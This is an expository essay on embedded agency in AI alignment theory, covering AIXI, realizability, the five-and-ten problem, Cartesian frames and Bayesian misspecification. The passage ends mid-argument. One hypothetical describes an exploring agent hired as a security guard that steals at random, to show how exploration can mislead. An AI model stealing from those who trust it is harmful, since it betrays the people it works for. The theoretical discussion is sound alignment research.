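# Why embedded agency matters for AI alignment: the risk of building optimizers on false assumptions

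## What is an optimizer, and what does it mean for one to be part of its world?

An optimizer is a system that selects actions by how highly it rates their expected results. Examples include a chess program that scores the positions each move could lead to and a route planner that compares travel times. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers share a mathematical account of how an ideal optimizer would learn and choose. That account usually places the optimizer outside the world it acts on, but real optimizers are physical objects inside it. Computers run hot, wear out, depend on a power supply, and are a tiny part of the world they have to predict.

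An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Embedded agency is the study of such agents, and is partly philosophy and partly mathematics. It matters to AI alignment, the field of making AI systems do what people intend, because several researchers have argued that a powerful machine built on the assumption that an agent stands outside its world could fail in ways that no amount of experience would correct.

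### Choosing and learning from outside

The standard account divides everything into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is the rest. The two take turns, with the agent sending an action and the environment returning an observation. In many models the observation includes a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes the agent and environment as separated by a barrier with only two slits, one for incoming sensory data and one for outgoing motor signals.

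A world state is one complete way the world could be, as the agent's model describes it. Utility is a number U(s) for how good the state s is by the agent's standards, and P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent takes action a. The rule for choosing is then

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

where "arg max" picks out the action for which the sum is largest. Most optimization is some variant on this, according to Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*: there is a space of options, a function that scores them, and a search for an option that scores highly.

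Suppose a delivery robot can take a glass vase upstairs by a ramp or by a lift. On-time delivery has a utility of 10, late delivery 6, and a broken vase 0. The robot assigns the ramp a 0.7 probability of on-time delivery and a 0.3 probability of a broken vase, so the ramp's expected utility is 7. It assigns the lift a 0.2 probability of on-time delivery and a 0.8 probability of late delivery, which gives 2 + 4.8 = 6.8, so it takes the ramp.

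The 0.7 has to come from somewhere. A hypothesis is a description of the world definite enough to give each possible observation a probability. The hypothesis class is the set of descriptions to which an agent can give any probability at all, and the prior is the probabilities the agent gives its hypotheses before it has seen any data. This robot's class has two members. Either the ramp is dry (prior 0.75), and the vase arrives safely nine times in ten, or the ramp is icy (prior 0.25), and the vase arrives safely one time in ten. That gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. When an observation e comes in, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis h:

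$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose the camera reports a shiny surface, as it does 80 percent of the time on ice and 20 percent on a dry ramp. The top line of the formula is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 for "icy" and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for "dry". P(e) is their sum, 0.35, so the probability of "icy" rises from 0.25 to about 0.57. The ramp's expected utility drops to about 4.4, so the robot takes the lift.

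### AIXI

A robot that can consider only dry ramps and icy ramps will not get far in an unfamiliar building. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed that limit, on paper, by giving an agent every hypothesis that a computer program can express. His AIXI is an uncomputable ideal agent that weighs all computable worlds by simplicity and picks the action with the highest expected reward. At step k, with plans that run to step m, its action is

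$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,T(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and T is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. For a given series of actions, the last sum includes every program that would output exactly the observations o and rewards r in question, and weights each by 2^(−ℓ(q)). Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds count most. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already observed drop out, which is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that make definite predictions. The square brackets contain the total reward still to come. To the left of the brackets, each sum averages over what the environment might send back (up to a constant that does not affect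 the choice), and each "max" takes the best action at that point. The two alternate, like moves and replies in a chess program's search.

In a simplified case, the agent considers only two programs and plans one step ahead. The action can be 0 or 1. A 3-bit program gives a reward equal to the action, and a 5-bit program gives the opposite reward. Action 1 scores 1/8 and action 0 scores 1/32, so the agent chooses 1. If the reward is 0, the agent rules out the 3-bit program and chooses 0 from then on.

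The full AIXI does this with infinitely many programs, which no computer can manage. It is of interest as an ideal, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it was originally proposed as a "gold standard" of general intelligence. AIXI's weighting comes from a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Soares cites Solomonoff's 1978 proof that the method's predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data.

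That proof assumes realizability, which means that the true world is in the hypothesis class. Game theorists say that such a prior has "a grain of truth". Misspecification means that no hypothesis in the class is true. Solomonoff's class is so large that realizability seems a safe assumption for an observer outside a computable world, but it is much less safe for an observer inside the world, if only because AIXI is not itself computable.

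### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what this picture leaves out. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He is smart enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't part of the game.

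Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI "dualistic" because the model separates them from their world and connects them to it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Other writers say "Cartesian", after Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct. In a 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter also call the original AIXI a Cartesian dualist. They repeat the comparison with a person playing a video game, where nothing on the screen can overwrite how the player makes choices.

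Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant give four features of an embedded agent like her:

- She has no clearly defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as the rest of the world.

They warn against treating these as four separate topics. For example, a world much larger than Emmy might contain copies of her, and then it is unclear which events in that world count as her output.

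These features make the formulas above hard to apply. The choice rule needs P(s | a) for every available action, but Emmy's action is part of her world, so she may be able to predict it. If the delivery robot already knows that it will take the lift, the probability that it takes the ramp is 0, and the probability of a broken vase given the ramp is 0/0, which is undefined. Bayes' rule needs a set of complete hypotheses, but Emmy doesn't have room to store even one complete description of a world that includes her.

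The missing channels are harder to picture, but Soares's Heating Up game illustrates them. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, for a reward of 1. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, for a reward of 10, but working out how to do X requires a very heavy computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. So the reward for X depends on how hot the agent's hardware ran while it was working out X. AIXI evaluates an action by feeding it to a program and reading off the reward. That procedure can't give an answer here, because the same action can earn 10 or 0. Soares concludes that no pairing of a separate agent with a separate environment can represent the game.

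Emmy would need naturalized induction, which is learning about a world that contains the learner as one of its physical parts. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger describes the open problem of designing a method of reasoning that treats the reasoner, its data and its conclusions as physical things.

### Where an assumption can sit

The claim that a machine "assumes" it stands outside the world is ambiguous. The assumption could be in the machine's prior, in the limits of what it can consider, or in the beliefs of its designers, and each case needs a different remedy.

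An assumption in the prior gives the alternatives a low probability, and data can overturn it. Suppose the delivery robot starts out almost certain that the ramp is dry, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ice. Each shiny reading multiplies the odds of ice by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Five independent shiny readings multiply them by 1,024, which raises the odds from 1 to 999 to slightly better than even.

Suppose that the jolt at the foot of the ramp can corrupt the robot's memory, but every hypothesis in the robot's class concerns only the ramp's surface and the camera's readings. The corrupting jolt then has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so no evidence can raise this probability, and strange readings only shift probability between "dry" and "icy". Other parts of an agent's architecture can also rule out a possibility permanently. Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, points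 out that AIXI's formula computes all of its future actions from its memories by the same procedure, so AIXI never considers a future in which damage has changed how it chooses. A built-in assumption is an assumption fixed by an agent's design so that no observation can lead the agent to drop it.

Bensinger distinguished errors that come from too little data from errors that come from a bad starting point. A newborn makes errors of the first kind and outgrows them. One of his readers put the charge against AIXI more bluntly: "AIXI doesn't just believe it's Cartesian. It's structurally unable to believe otherwise." Another commenter, a practising statistician, replied that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that can model entire universes, and doubted that an approximation of AIXI would be incapable of learning that it is part of one. Much of the later dispute is about whether such an agent could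 learn from evidence that it is part of the world, or is incapable of even considering the possibility.

A false assumption can also be in the designer's theory without being in the machine, even when the machine's software has no explicit hypotheses. Engineers who think of a robot as a box that takes in pictures and puts out motor commands will test it on thousands of pictures and grade the commands, but they may not think to test what happens when the computer is shaken. People can revise a theory that fails, so this kind of error is correctable in principle, provided that the failure is visible and that they survive it and can still make repairs.

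### The argument and its history

The case for worrying about embedded agency comes down to four premises:

1. The standard theories of optimizers assume that an agent stands outside its world, exchanges only actions and observations with it, and has a true description of it among its hypotheses.
2. These assumptions are false of every physical machine.
3. A powerful machine built on them can fail in ways that it cannot correct.
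4. A theory that does without them would avoid those failures.

Someone could accept the first two premises without accepting the third. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes, after all, and bridges don't fall down as a result. Demski and Garrabrant anticipate this reply. Their objection is that AIXI idealizes the wrong thing, not that it is an idealization or that it is impossible to run. An embedded agent faces several problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a close approximation to AIXI need not be a close approximation to a good embedded agent. If they are right, this supports the third premise, which is most plausible when the false assumption is built into the optimizer and needs more support when the error is only in the designer's theory. The fourth premise claims more than it may seem to, because finding a fault in one theory does not show that a better one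 exists, or that the people who build powerful machines would use it.

The argument took shape over about six years. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), offered what they called the first formal measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes and can modify. In posts on the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014, Bensinger drew on arguments by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to turn the complaint about AIXI into a research problem. Soares tried to state that problem formally in a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and tied it to the reliability of machines smarter than people. Demski and Garrabrant, at the same institute, gave the subject its present name with their 2018 series, Embedded Agency.

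The first two premises have since found support well outside that circle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google with Hutter as a co-author, criticizes standard reinforcement learning (training by reward) for treating agents as "decoupled" from their environment. It replaces the environment with a "universe" that includes the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues have a different motive, which is to build AI systems that learn well alongside other learning systems. They show that agents that model themselves this way can reach forms of cooperation that decoupled agents can't. This is a reason to want the new theory, but not evidence that machines built on the old one are dangerous.

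## Which assumptions of the standard theories are false of every physical machine?

The standard theories of optimizers rely on five assumptions that bear on embedded agents:

1. The true world is in the agent's hypothesis class.
2. The agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.
3. Outcomes are a known function of the agent's actions, which arrive through fixed channels.
4. Nothing can alter the agent's own computation.
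5. World states come in a known vocabulary, with a utility attached to each.

Not every theory needs all five assumptions. AIXI doesn't need utilities for world states, because it receives its rewards with its observations. Some of the assumptions are nearly true of a well-built computer, but one is false of any machine that can reason about arithmetic.

### The true world is in the hypothesis class

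Proofs that Bayesian learners succeed usually need realizability. Solomonoff's convergence proof is one example, and *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes another from game theory. Suppose the players of an infinitely repeated game each give some prior probability to the strategies the others actually use, and each plays the best reply to its beliefs. Then their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Without realizability, AIXI is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as any computable predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that all existing proofs that it *acts* well assume realizability.

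Demski and Garrabrant make the best-known argument that an embedded agent can't meet this assumption. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of the agent. That self-model would be as big as the agent, which leaves no room to model the rest of the world.

The objection is that a description can be far smaller than the thing it describes, and that a thing can even contain a full description of itself. Consider this instruction:

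> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can print its own code. Programmers call such a program a quine, and the same trick lets a program use its own code in a calculation. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) note in *Reflective Oracles* that two programs can even have access to each other's code in this way. So a program can contain an exact description of a world that contains the program. The rules of chess fit on a page, although no library could hold all the possible games, and the laws of physics might be short too. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

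The size argument is therefore wrong about descriptions, but a version of it holds for simulations. Suppose a robot's computer takes n steps to simulate the whole world step by step, including the robot, up to a moment after the simulation ends. The simulated period includes those n steps and at least one more. Simulating each step takes the computer at least one real step, so the simulation takes at least n + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes n. A faster computer doesn't help, because the robot then has to simulate the faster computer. The argument rules out only full simulation. A robot can still predict that it will stop at a red light without simulating every step of its own braking.

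Soares applies a similar argument to a learner that considers every program up to a certain length and runs each for at most a fixed number of steps per turn. If the limits are 20 bits and 1,000 steps, the learner runs roughly a million programs, so one turn takes it about a billion steps. Any program that simulates a world containing this learner needs at least that many steps per turn, a million times the limit. The learner therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. A faster program that doesn't simulate the learner might still reproduce everything it observes, as long as the learner's calculations don't affect its observations. If they do, for example because heat from the processor trips a sensor, the learner may have no hypothesis that fits.

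### Worlds that contain a second AIXI

AIXI has unlimited computing power and its hypotheses are computer programs, but no computer program can do what AIXI does, however long it runs. Suppose some program P could, like AIXI, learn to predict every computable sequence of bits. Then we could write a program D that runs P at each step and outputs whichever bit P gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are equally likely. D is a program, so its output is a computable sequence, but P never gives the correct bit better than even odds. P therefore fails to learn this sequence, which contradicts the assumption that it could learn them all, so no such program can exist.

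Solomonoff's method gets around D by being uncomputable, which also excludes it from the programs it considers. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this a "pretty fundamental flaw". A predictor of this kind needs more computing power than the environment it predicts, so that environment can't contain an equally powerful predictor. A version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions along with its observations has the same problem. Wyeth and Hutter observe that the process that generates this history is outside the hypothesis class, and their analysis treats the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

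A second AIXI is outside the class for the same reason. Suppose two AIXIs play matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Each AIXI looks for a program that explains its opponent's choices, but its opponent isn't a program.

Unlimited computing power and full information wouldn't be enough to solve the game either. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano consider two deterministic machines that know each other's code. Suppose each can predict the other. If the first machine is going to play heads, the second foresees this and plays tails. The first foresees that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it was going to play heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each machine tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes, because each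 run contains a run of the other. Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting each player choose at random with equal odds, but they treat players as special objects, listed in the rules of the game separately from the world. Reflective oracles, which give random answers where a fixed one would be contradictory, allow the same solution without treating players as special objects.

Physical machines are computable, but they may still have AIXI's problem. Leike and colleagues give an example with much simpler players. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player always does better in that round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other player defects, then defect forever". The best reply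 to any mixture of these strategies also has this form, so the players can have true hypotheses about each other. But if they also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues call this "rather typical".

A physical machine can satisfy realizability in a small enough world. This becomes hard when the hypothesis class is rich and the world contains other reasoners as capable as the machine.

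### The agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs

A compact, true description of the world is of little use to an agent that can't work out what it implies. Standard probability theory rules this situation out by assuming logical omniscience, meaning that the agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Such an agent always knows the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation, which it needs to apply Bayes' rule. It is also safe from Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens.

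A physical machine has limited time, so it has to estimate the answers to questions it hasn't finished working out. Suppose a robot knows the definition of π but hasn't computed the trillionth digit, so it gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. It should be willing to sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and likewise for any other digit. Someone who has computed the digit buys the winning ticket, and the robot loses 90 cents. This loss was certain from the start, because a digit of π couldn't have turned out differently.

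A better computer would solve the problem for that digit, but not in general. Demski and Garrabrant cite Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent and sufficiently rich logical system leaves some statements undecided, and that no computable extension of the system decides them all. It follows that no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with such a system, so any probabilities a machine can compute will contradict each other somewhere. This is the most clearly false of the five assumptions, since it fails for every machine that reasons about arithmetic or about other programs.

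It also limits the quine objection, because a robot may have the true hypothesis in its memory and still be unable to use it. Suppose the delivery robot's hypothesis is that the lift follows a certain scheduling program, but the robot doesn't have time to run the program before the lift arrives. When the lift arrives, the robot can't tell whether its hypothesis predicted this, so it doesn't know whether to raise or lower the hypothesis's probability.

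### Outcomes are a known function of actions

The rule for choosing compares the expected utility of all the available actions, so applying it requires knowing what would happen if the agent took an action that it won't take. A chess program gets this from the rules of chess, which define the position after every legal move. Standard decision theory assumes that an agent in the world can likewise determine the result of any available action, which makes "the best action" well defined.

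An embedded agent may be able to predict its own action. This led the delivery robot to divide by zero, which an engineer would probably notice. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent gets a definite but wrong answer.

The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Let A be the value of the note it takes and U the money it receives. The world's code simply sets U equal to A. The agent knows this code and its own, which tells it to do the following:

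- Search for a long but limited time for proofs of statements of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y".
- If the search finds a proof in which x is greater than y, take the 5.
- Otherwise, take the 10.

This looks safe, since the 5 is worth less. But let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent can prove P:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
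2. In that case U = 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because A = 10 is false, and in formal logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after it.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent knows both pieces of code, so it can go through steps 1 and 2 itself and prove this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

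$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

5. So P is provable. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.

The proof contains no error. The agent takes the 5, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true, and so is "if I take the 10, I get a million". The mistake is to use such a statement to predict what taking the 10 would lead to. Thinking longer makes this mistake more likely, because finding the proof takes a long search.

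Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the 10 only by default. An agent that looked for the shortest proofs first, and acted on whichever it found, would take the 10 in this simple world. But if the world's code is harder to predict, a spurious proof can be shorter than the genuine one. They also consider the reply that a real machine is never sure what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This uncertainty makes the probabilities well defined but not necessarily sensible. Suppose that a robot almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to go badly, because a damaged robot does many things badly. Turning left for that reason is a mistake, because the right-hand path may be good.

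### What random exploration repairs

The problem can also arise when an agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a forum post by Garrabrant, describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a market of betting programs. Suppose that one program holds most of the money and bets that taking the 10 would pay badly. The agent relies on the market's estimate and takes the 5. The bet was conditional on taking the 10, so the market cancels it. The program loses nothing and can bet the same way in the next round, and the agent never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

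One remedy is to have the agent ignore its calculations with a small probability ε (epsilon) and pick an action at random, so that it takes every action now and then. The trader's bet then sometimes counts, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a fraction ε of the rounds. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will act at random, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

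Exploration creates two problems, and the obvious one is accidents. If one available action would wreck the robot, and the robot tries it at random once in a thousand decisions on average, it has about a 63 percent chance of wrecking itself within a thousand decisions.

The other drawback is that a random action can have different results from the same action taken on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's code, and won't hire anyone who would steal. If the agent steals at random once hired, the theft might go well, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and might forgive a one-off. But if the agent concluded that stealing works and made it a policy, it would not get hired. Exploration can therefore mislead an agent about actions whose results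 depend on someone predicting them, though it corrects beliefs about other actions.

Commenters on Garrabrant's post pointed out that some idealized agents that reason by proof solve the five-and-ten problem without exploring, and one suggested that the difficulty lies in the approximation, not the ideal. Garrabrant and Demski themselves write that they aren't worried that intelligent machines will have trouble working out their own actions. People who know they will take the $10 still take it, but no theory yet explains how. The five-and-ten problem is evidence of a gap in the theory of choice, but only weak evidence about how any actual machine would fail.

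### Actions arrive through fixed channels

The five-and-ten agent has at least one clear action, taking a banknote. In Soares's Heating Up game, it is unclear what counts as an action, because heat from the agent's hardware affects the prizes although nobody listed it as an output. Copies cause a similar difficulty. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, a choice made by that code happens in two places at once. This already matters in practice, since Meulemans and colleagues mention that several AI systems can be instances of the same base model.

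Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, offer a way to describe such cases without assuming that there is one correct line between agent and world. They start with a set W of world states. A Cartesian frame over W consists of a set A of ways the agent could be, a set E of ways the environment could be, and a rule that combines each pair into a world state:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W$$

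A frame is a table with a row for each option of the agent, a column for each state of the environment, and a world state in each cell. Different frames can describe the same set of world states, W, with a different boundary between agent and environment in each.

Suppose that two identical robots play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One frame counts the first robot as the agent and the second as part of the environment. The numbers in this table are the first robot's reward in each world state:

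| | Second robot cooperates | Second robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **First robot defects** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting is better in both columns, so the choice rule picks it. Another frame counts the shared code as the agent. Both robots do whatever the code chooses, so the table has two rows and one column. Cooperating gives 3 and defecting gives 1, so the same rule now picks cooperation. The robots, the game and the rewards are the same in both frames. Only the line between agent and environment has moved. The standard theories fix this line before the calculation starts, so using them doesn't require justifying it.

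Frames also let us define control and observation. An agent controls a fact if one of its options makes the fact true in every environment and another makes it false in every environment. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that works like the first when the fact is true and like the second when the fact is false. No agent can both control and observe the same fact. If it could, it would have the option "if the fact is true, make it false, and if it is false, make it true", which has no consistent result. An agent therefore can't observe its own choice within a single frame, so a single frame can't represent the self-knowledge behind the five-and-ten problem.

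The theory doesn't determine which frame an agent should use. A robot vacuum cleaner works well with the obvious frame, in which bumps are inputs and wheel movements are outputs. Assuming fixed channels does no harm when every reasonable way to draw the line between agent and environment leads to the same choice, but for the two identical robots, the choice depends on where the line is drawn.

### Nothing can alter the agent's own computation

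A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action. Standard theories compare policies by their value, which is the total reward to expect if one policy π picks every action:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m \mid \text{every action comes from } \pi\,\right]$$

Suppose the delivery robot plugs into a charger at step 3, and the charger installs new software. From step 4 on, a different policy picks the actions, so V(π) is the value of a future that won't happen.

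Flint (2021) calls this the fixed policy assumption in *Pitfalls of the agent model*. The basic theorems of reinforcement learning depend on it. So does inverse reinforcement learning, which infers someone's goals from their behaviour and would have far too many possible answers if those goals could change from one step to the next. Flint notes that older planning and control algorithms and the economist's model of a rational person also depend on it. Researchers could add actions that modify the policy, but Flint argues that if every part of the policy is open to modification, most of what they have built on the model stops working.

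The theory treats the learning procedure as part of one fixed policy, so learning is consistent with the assumption. The theory leaves out changes to the agent from other causes, such as heat, radiation, a technician's edit or the agent's own tampering.

On an ordinary computer the assumption is nearly true. Memory cells drift and cosmic rays flip bits, but error correction fixes almost all of these errors, and Flint expects his robot vacuum cleaner to run the same program for a long time. Engineers can treat the remaining failures as rare accidents. They can't do this with a machine that can access its own files or hardware, because such a machine can change its own policy. Error correction doesn't prevent a change made through the normal write procedure, because it only protects against random damage.

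### World states come with utilities attached

The choice rule also needs a utility U(s) for each world state, so the agent has to make predictions about the same states that its designers assigned utilities to. The delivery robot meets this condition because its designers wrote both lists of states, so it can choose actions directly from its predictions.

Soares shows how hard the match becomes when a machine builds its own model of the world. Suppose its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. This is about as precise as a goal can be. But a learner like AIXI represents the world as a program and a history of actions and observations, and nothing in the program is labeled "carbon". Someone has to find the part of the program that corresponds to atoms before the machine can count any diamond. If the best model turns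 out to be quantum mechanical, it may contain only a complicated, approximate counterpart of an atom.

Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology here is the set of things a model describes, and the crisis comes when a better model no longer contains the things the agent's goal refers to. Suppose the delivery robot replaces its three outcomes (on time, late and broken) with a detailed model of pieces of glass. It then needs a way to translate the new states into the old ones. One translation counts a vase as intact if it has its original shape, and another counts it as intact if it is a single piece of glass. The two translations agree on every vase the robot has carried so far, but if someone breaks a vase and carefully glues it together, the first assigns it the utility of an intact vase and the second that of a broken one. The robot can't tell from its past experience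 which translation its designers meant.

Demski and Garrabrant note that people seem to cope with new physics. People value things such as friends and houses, which belong to a high-level description of the world, and that description still held after physicists discovered that solid objects are mostly empty space. A machine's goals might also survive new physics if they were defined at that level. Demski and Garrabrant leave open what would happen if the high-level description changed radically.

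A physical machine could satisfy this assumption more easily than the other four. A thermostat will never have an ontological crisis, because its vocabulary consists of temperatures and will never grow. A designer can also give a more complicated machine a fixed vocabulary, but doing so limits what the machine can discover. Soares argues that a theory of ideal learning can't include that limit, because physicists once thought the world was Newtonian, and a machine meant to surpass its designers' science has to be able to discover that their vocabulary was wrong.

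## Why might evidence fail to correct a built-in false assumption?

Whether evidence corrects a Bayesian agent's false assumption depends mainly on whether the agent's prior gave the truth any probability. If it did, a theorem limits the total error of the agent's predictions over all time. Otherwise, the agent can grow more and more confident of something false, and its mistakes can affect which data it sees.

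### What realizability guarantees

The theorem measures error by relative entropy. If p(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) is the probability the agent gives it, the relative entropy is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This error, measured in nats, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. For example, expecting a fair coin to land heads 71 percent of the time is an error of about 0.1 nats per flip.

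Suppose that the true hypothesis, μ, has prior weight w. The probability that the agent gives to a series of observations, ξ(x), is a weighted average over all its hypotheses. One term of that average is wμ(x), and no term is negative, so

$$\xi(x) \ge w\,\mu(x) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

When μ generates the data, the expected value of the logarithm on the left is the sum of the expected errors at each step. The total expected error is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the series is (Hutter, 2006, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*).

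If w is 2^(−20), or about one in a million, the limit is 13.9 nats. On average, the agent therefore makes at most 139 errors of 0.1 nats or more, however long it runs. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives a similar limit for guesses. If someone who knew the truth would never guess wrong, the agent's expected number of wrong guesses is at most 2 ln(1/w), or about 28. The guesses in this theorem don't affect what happens next.

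Reducing the prior w from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles the limit. But ln(1/w) grows without bound as w approaches zero, so at w = 0 the theorem guarantees nothing, and no data can raise the prior above zero.

Whether a prior of zero does harm depends on the question. Hutter gives the example of an observer who considers every possible fraction of black ravens equally likely. The hypothesis that all ravens are black is a single point in a continuous range, so its prior is zero, and it stays at zero however many black ravens the observer sees. After 1,000 black ravens, the observer still gives the next one a 99.9 percent chance of being black, because the class contains fractions arbitrarily close to 1. But if there are a million ravens in total, the observer gives only a 0.1 percent chance that all of them are black.

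### Belief gathers on the closest hypothesis

The agent's probabilities must add up to 1 even when every hypothesis is false. Under standard conditions, almost all the probability ends up on the hypothesis with the smallest relative entropy from the truth. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) traces this result to a 1966 paper by the statistician R. H. Berk.

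In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) sketch the reason for the case of two hypotheses. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. If D₁ and D₂ are their relative entropies from the truth, then after n observations the odds of the first against the second are roughly

$$\text{prior odds} \times e^{\,n(D_2 - D_1)}$$

Only the difference between D₁ and D₂ matters. Even if both were large, the agent would become nearly certain of the hypothesis with the smaller value.

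Suppose someone installs a bright lamp above the delivery robot's ramp, and the camera now reports a shiny surface 60 percent of the time although the ramp is dry. The robot has no hypothesis about lamps, so it still multiplies the odds of ice by 4 after each shiny reading and divides them by 4 after each dull one. After 60 shiny readings and 40 dull ones, the odds have risen by a factor of 4^20, about a trillion. The robot is now practically certain that the dry ramp is icy, and another hundred readings like these will make it more certain.

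Jewson contrasts misspecification with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as data come in. More data generally don't cure misspecification, and they also make the agent overconfident. In large samples, a Bayesian's 95 percent interval contains the right value about 95 percent of the time if the model is true, but if the model is false, it may contain even the best available value less often than that.

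Belief need not settle at all if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities: that it lands heads one time in three, or two times in three. Each head doubles the odds in favour of "two in three", and each tail halves them. If the agent starts with even odds, they become

$$2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. An agent that has seen 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails gives odds of 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1, that the coin lands heads two times in three. After that many flips, there is a 94 percent chance that the agent gives one of its two false hypotheses a probability above 99 percent.

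The agent also keeps changing which bias it favours. The difference between the number of heads and tails is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero, so the agent will at some point become just as certain of the opposite bias. Demski and Garrabrant list endless oscillation, badly calibrated probabilities and bad estimates of averages among the troubles that can follow when realizability fails, and the coin produces all three. The agent would also lose money on average if it bet on its beliefs, since when convinced that heads has a two in three chance, it would pay up to 66 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads and is worth 50 cents.

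If the agent also assigned a prior of just one in a million to the coin being fair, a few hundred flips would usually make that the most probable hypothesis.

### When Bayes' rule misses the best hypothesis

The coin agent's hypothesis class contains no good hypothesis. The statistician Peter Grünwald and his colleagues have shown that a Bayesian can also miss a good hypothesis that is in its class, if the class is misspecified in some other respect.

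In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) fitted curves to artificial data. For each point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they picked x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to random noise. On tails, they put the point at exactly (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line y = 0, which was in the hypothesis class and had a substantial prior. The only false assumption, shared by every hypothesis, was that the noise is equally large for all values of x.

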